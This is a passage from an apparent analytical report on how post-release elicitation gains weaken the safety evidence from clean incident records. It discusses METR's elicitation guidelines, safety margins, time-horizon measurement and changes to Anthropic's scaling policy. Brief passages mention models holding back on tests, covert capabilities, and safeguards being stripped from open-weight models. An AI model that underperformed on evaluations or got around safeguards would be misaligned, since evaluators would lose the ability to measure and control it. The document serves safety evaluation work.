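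After release, fine-tuning, scaffolds and longer runs can all raise a model's success rate at each step, so the model may move down the table with no change in its incident record until it reaches the last row. Later gains therefore undermine a clean record most when the hazard is a threshold hazard.

### Public use as a test

Public use is a form of elicitation, and millions of users try a wider variety of things with a model than any testing team can. If a popular model has been public for two years and nobody has got it to do something, it may seem likely that the model can't do it. Outsiders got more out of models than experienced testers had, both on the ARC-AGI-3 games and in Palisade's hacking contest.

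In the worked example, public use raises q by an amount that depends on the number of serious attempts at the particular task, not the number of users. Suppose each serious attempt has a 1% chance of bringing out the ability. Ten independent attempts give a q of about 0.1, while 230 give about 0.9. A model with 100 million users who write emails and summarise documents may have had fewer than ten serious attempts at a rare and dangerous task.

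Attempts are also not independent. People copy one another's prompts and scaffolds, so a thousand attempts may test only a few methods, and none can test a method that nobody has invented yet. The Bayesian example needs q for the past year, but a release decision also depends on what people will be able to try over the following years.

Secrecy weakens the objection further. People who find a better way to write code often publish it, but criminals who find a better way to break into networks have good reason not to. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign while monitoring its own service. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the victims might have discovered the intrusions without learning that a model was involved. Such secrecy lowers r, the chance that success leads to an incident people can attribute to the model.

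Public use is strong evidence about popular, harmless tasks. If programmers have spent a year trying to get a model to do a common job and it still fails, the model probably can't do it with the methods of the time. A year of public use is much weaker evidence about tasks that few people attempt or admit to attempting.

### New models, weak tests and working safeguards

Another objection is that late gains on old models hardly matter, because better models soon replace them. Attackers will presumably use the best model they can get, and GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview both showed how much capability new weights can add.

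The objection is probably right about where most new danger comes from. But it doesn't make clean records more reliable, because the newest and most capable model always has the shortest record. Developers can point to their earlier models, but those are a small sample. If a developer starts with no idea how often its releases turn out to be safe, and the first n are safe, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will be safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight safe releases. They think even this is probably optimistic because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way, which is true of any model designed to be more capable.

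Gains found in older models after release also matter more when a developer restricts access to its newest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Everyone else has to get as much capability as they can from models that are already public.

A clean record provides little information when elicitation is poor, but an elicitation gap is not itself a sign of danger. In the worked example, a clean record under weak elicitation lowers the probability of the dangerous ability only from 0.3 to 0.28, and a starting value of 0.01 would also have stayed about where it was. Anyone who believes that a model is dangerous still needs positive evidence, such as partial success in tests or a similar model that has the ability.

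Learning that a past test was weak can still raise the probability that a model has an ability. Suppose an assessor lowered the probability from 50% to 30% because the model failed a test that was thought to reveal the ability, if present, 57% of the time. If the scaffold was so poor that the test would have revealed it only 10% of the time, the probability should have fallen to just 47%. The assessor should now raise the estimate because most of the reason for lowering it is gone, even though the discovery is not itself evidence that the ability exists.

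Safeguards and lack of motive can also produce a clean record. In the last row of the first table, someone almost certainly elicits the ability, but filters and account bans stop nine out of ten successes from leading to a visible incident. The probability that the ability exists falls only to 0.28, the same as when hardly anyone elicits it. The calculation depends on the product of q and r, so we can't tell from the incident record alone which was low. If few people want to commit the harm, both may be low.

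This may not matter to the company running the service while the safeguards keep working. A clean record is evidence that the model and its safeguards are safe together, and the public depends on both. But safeguards can fail quickly, and users can remove many of them from an open-weight model. The model then runs in conditions like those in the first row of the table, although its record comes from conditions like those in the last row.

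### The 2025 debate about an overhang

The weight a clean record deserves depends on how much of a model's capability people have not yet brought out. In 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about whether current models had a large "overhang", meaning useful abilities that better elicitation would reveal.

Some people thought a model might cross a danger threshold well before any test detected it. They pointed out that AI companies were racing to build the next model and put much less effort into finding out what their existing ones could do. People had discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release. Developers had learned a great deal from three years of work on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and would probably learn a great deal more in another three, though nobody could predict what.

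Claude made many mistakes when Anthropic let it run a small shop. The company thought these very likely came from a lack of suitable tools and instructions. Programming agents, which companies had put far more work into, seemed to make fewer errors of this kind.

The sceptics replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because developers now used reinforcement learning to bring out much of what their models could easily do. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a set of software repair tasks with little more than a command line, not far below the 74% it reached with a better set-up. METR's work on scaffolds had also improved performance much less than OpenAI's own training had. One sceptic asked for examples of tasks that current models failed but could do with better elicitation. In their experience, models failed on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because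 they did not reason well enough, which no scaffold would fix.

The sceptics conceded that the first reasoning models had revealed an overhang in post-training. One also thought that using very large amounts of computing per answer might bring results 6 to 12 months early, though the price would make this somewhat impractical. The same person found it plausible that a decent elicitation effort could make models much more helpful for biological weapons, in which case open-weight models were more dangerous than they seemed.

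Evidence from 2026 supports each side on different tasks. METR's comparison of scaffolds on software tasks matched the sceptics' expectations, while GPT-5.6 Sol's results on puzzle games fit the case for a large overhang. The sceptics' point about cost now looks weak for hacking tasks, where the UK AI Security Institute's longer runs produced large gains at low cost.

The overhang differs so much between tasks that an assessor needs a separate value of q for each dangerous task. After a year of public use, q may reasonably be close to 0.9 for an ability that ordinary programming work would have brought out. For a rare skill that few people have seriously tried to bring out, a value around 0.1 may be more reasonable, and a clean year should then change the assessor's mind very little.

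## Allowing for later gains before release

A developer that expects people to find better methods after release can look for those methods itself, so that its tests are more likely to reveal a dangerous ability. It can also leave a safety margin by restricting a model while its measured capability is still some distance below the level judged dangerous.

### Separating fixable failures from real ones

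METR has drafted guidelines for the first task. They are meant to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without doing all of that work.

The testers first give the model the best set-up they have. At a minimum, they fine-tune it to follow instructions and use tools, and let it reason in writing, run commands and manage tasks that are too long to fit in its input. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest.

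They then run the model on a set of practice tasks, called a development set, and read through its failures. Under the guidelines, they treat a failure differently depending on how easily someone could fix it.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The model refuses, or a software error cuts off its instructions | Fix every case, including in the final test |
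| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to improve it on the practice tasks, then let any remaining failures count |
| Trade-off: a fix for one task may cause trouble on another | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either fix every case, or work on the main causes in practice and let the rest count |

Practice ends when the testers have removed all spurious failures and dealt with every major cause of the remaining failures. If new causes keep appearing, the testers may stop after dealing with the five biggest.

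The final score comes from held-out tasks, because repeated adjustments may have fitted the scaffold to the practice tasks. Suppose a model solves 8 of 20 held-out tasks. It refuses three, the software crashes on two, and the model reasons wrongly on seven. The testers can fix the five spurious failures and rerun those tasks, or count them as successes, which raises the score from 40% to 65%. Counting them is cautious, since the model might have failed some of the five anyway.

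The testers then check their results. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the held-out ones suggests overfitting, and failures on easy tasks suggest weak elicitation. The testers can also try their procedure on an older model or a password-locked one. Finally, they state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and another team can later try to find one.

The hardest part is deciding which failures are real. METR's examples of real failures include difficulty fitting the necessary information from a long task into the model's input. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem with puzzle games, and two memory settings nearly tripled its score. A tester could have blamed either the model or the scaffold, so the safety margin has to cover failures that look real until somebody finds a fix. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not run a full evaluation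 with them.

### How large a margin has to be

Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours, and its developer considers 8-hour tasks dangerous, which leaves a fourfold safety margin. When AISI gave models more tokens on hacking tasks, its estimate of the task length frontier models could handle rose sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14. The same gain would take this model well past 8 hours. To allow for it, the developer would have to restrict any model that measured above about 1 hour 9 minutes (8 hours divided by 7).

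Running the test with the larger token budget would be better. The measurement would then include the sevenfold gain, and the margin would only have to cover methods the testers could not try.

Measurement error can also reduce the margin. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human working times behind METR's estimates. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 2 hours could then have a true horizon of 4.6 hours, leaving a margin of 1.7 instead of 4. Covering both this error and a sevenfold gain would take a margin of about 16, which puts the limit at half an hour. Some of the error cancels out, though, if the 8-hour danger line is based on the same human times.

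The same multiple can also represent very different gains in capability at different points on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of the human time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

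A fourfold margin between 2 and 8 hours thus reflects a substantial difference in ability, while a slight improvement could erase one between 5 and 20 minutes. The half-hour limit in the example is at the edge of the flat region. A model measured at 10 minutes would be below the limit but might be only slightly weaker than one at 30.

### What evaluators can still measure

To calculate a margin, testers need tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its set had relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) put the number of such tasks at perhaps a dozen for models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. If a model passes nearly everything, testers learn only that its horizon is at least as long as their longest tasks, and that length may be below the danger line.

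METR published a larger update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones. If the best models' time horizon keeps doubling about every four months, as it has recently, then in about eight months they could do new tasks four times as long as those they can manage today.

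The update did find clear limits on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Quick fine-tuning is less likely to remove these weaknesses, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is hard to define.

Hacking gives much clearer feedback, which developers can use to train models and attackers can use to improve their agents. Evaluators may therefore run out of difficult tests first in hacking, where gains after release have been large.

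### Who the testers stand in for

Testers must match the likely attackers in labour and skill, which can be fairly easy. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who try to get dangerous help from a model. The contractors probably outnumber the likely lone terrorists and have more skill. If they fail, a lone terrorist with the same tools will probably fail too.

The contractors are weaker than the worldwide community of open-source programmers, but this matters less because they can use anything the community publishes, just as a terrorist can. They cannot use methods that nobody has invented yet. Redwood Research therefore suggests dividing time into short periods and treating conditions as fixed within each one. The developer would test the model under conditions at least as favourable to attackers as the current ones, and repeat the test as scaffolds and training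 methods improve.

If a developer retests a model regularly and keeps its weights secure on its own servers, each result only has to hold until the next test. Once the weights are open, the results from before release have to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, whatever researchers invent in that time.

The testers also need to make sure the model isn't holding back. Fine-tuning can help, but examples written by people may teach the model a poor strategy. Redwood Research mentions a set of AI research tasks where agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one that used its own approach. So even a strong human team that relies on human examples can underestimate a model.

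Goemans and colleagues similarly propose that developers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. They report that developers are increasingly doing this.

Suppose the attacker is a group of three programmers with $50,000 and one year. The testers would spend $50,000 on computing, use the best public scaffolds, and keep a margin for methods likely to appear within the year. They should also allow for falling prices, which would let the group buy more attempts later.

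Assumptions about the attacker can determine a test's result. Wei and colleagues assumed a computing budget of under $36 for their hacking study, while OpenAI assumed millions of dollars in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. There is also no natural limit on how long an attacker can work on an open-weight model.

Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new methods, and re-testing released models when one appears. Developers could also work with outside testers or national security agencies that have restricted data. Forecasts could help set the margin for later gains, especially gains from extra computing, which follow fairly regular trends. Gains from scaffolds are harder to predict, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that safety decisions cannot yet rely much on forecasts.

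Some of their other proposals are aimed at companies that did not train the model. A company that builds a much more capable agent on someone else's model would take some responsibility for testing it. Cloud providers might look for unusual computing patterns, though privacy law and cost could make this impractical. Society can also make attacks harder regardless of which model an attacker uses, for example by having sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

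Goemans and colleagues partly accept the objection that the base model is still the main constraint. That objection is a good reason to focus on testing new models and spend less effort on old, weak ones. It does not justify a smaller margin for the newest models, because complex scaffolds may add more when the base model is strong.

### What developers and regulators require

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to keep to a numerical margin. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its first version, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between rounds of tests and a sixfold "scaling buffer" to allow for growth in the scale of training.

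In notes from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several answers. In one field, the company had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval to six months so that testers would not rush their elicitation.

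Even a buffer that Anthropic could measure might have been too small. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a typical enhancement improved performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, which would use up most of a sixfold buffer. Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning training, about tenfold, would exceed the buffer.

| | First version, 2023 | Versions from October 2024 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
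|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| Margin | Sixfold scaling buffer | Capability "sufficiently far" from the danger threshold | No number in the rules for Risk Reports |

The wording in the middle column comes from an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as the newest on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

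Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to cover all the models the company offers to the public and include their test results. The rules for these reports set no standard for elicitation and do not require Anthropic to rerun the tests. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not when a model that is already public gets a better scaffold.

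A report can be up to 30 days out of date when it is published, and the next may not follow for six months, so a new scaffold could go about seven months without a published assessment. GPT-5.6 Sol's large gains on puzzle games took only weeks. Anthropic may well test new scaffolds sooner, but the policy does not require it to.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it now relies on written arguments about risk. This is more honest than promising a buffer that nobody can measure, but it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

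The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not provide adequate safeguards in time. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In it, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this promise applies when the company has a clear lead over its competitors.

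Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, say that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind focus on assessing and reducing risks before deployment. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires monitoring after a model is on the market. Monitoring can reveal a new scaffold that no test before release could have included.

Regulators increasingly rely on the companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code. Signatories must then give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This could reward vague wording, since a company can't violate a commitment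 to re-test at set intervals if its framework doesn't include one.

### How much outsiders can check

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

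Risk analysis and evaluation, the area most relevant to safety margins, was the weakest. Even a combination of the best existing practices would score only 39% there, compared with 75% for governance. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without a clear limit, nobody can work out how far below it a model is. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

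The rating measures what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do, and the scores involve subjective judgement. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the 34% does not apply to the current version.

Outsiders can also look at published tests, but these often cover weaker models than a reader would expect. In the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, the median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index than the best model available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

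The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. For most papers, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their methods carefully may also choose better models, which would explain part of the difference.

Poor reporting of elicitation adds to the problem. Most full articles on reasoning models did not disclose whether reasoning was on, and 2.2% of abstracts did. Small shortcomings in elicitation can also compound. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, each preserve 95% of a model's performance, but together they preserve only 63%. At 90% each, they preserve only 39%. The calculation assumes the nine effects are independent, but in practice a good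 scaffold may make up for a poor prompt.

One proposal is for journals and funders to enforce a 13-item checklist for reporting the model version and how the testers elicited its performance. The checklist would let a safety assessor see how much elicitation the testers had left undone, but it could not make a weak test stronger.

### Acting on a re-test

When a re-test finds a new danger in a hosted model, the developer can add filters, remove tools, lower token limits or withdraw the model. For example, Anthropic expanded its safeguards to prevent people from using its models to find new ways to break widely used cryptography (*Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*).

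Suppose later enhancements double a released model's time horizon every six months. The model with a 2-hour horizon would reach 4 hours after six months and the 8-hour danger line after a year. If its developer hosts it and re-tests it after six months, the developer still has six months to restrict access. The margin only has to last until the developer notices the problem and acts, although this plan could fail if someone steals the weights or keeps an enhancement method secret.

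If the model is open-weight, the same re-test gives the same warning, but the developer cannot take back the copies. The developer can still warn others and withhold its next model, and governments and companies can strengthen their defences. The gains from one set of weights must eventually level off, so the model might never reach the danger line. Before release, the developer would need good evidence that it won't, from tests that include the fine-tuning and long runs an attacker could afford, and a larger margin than a hosted model needs.
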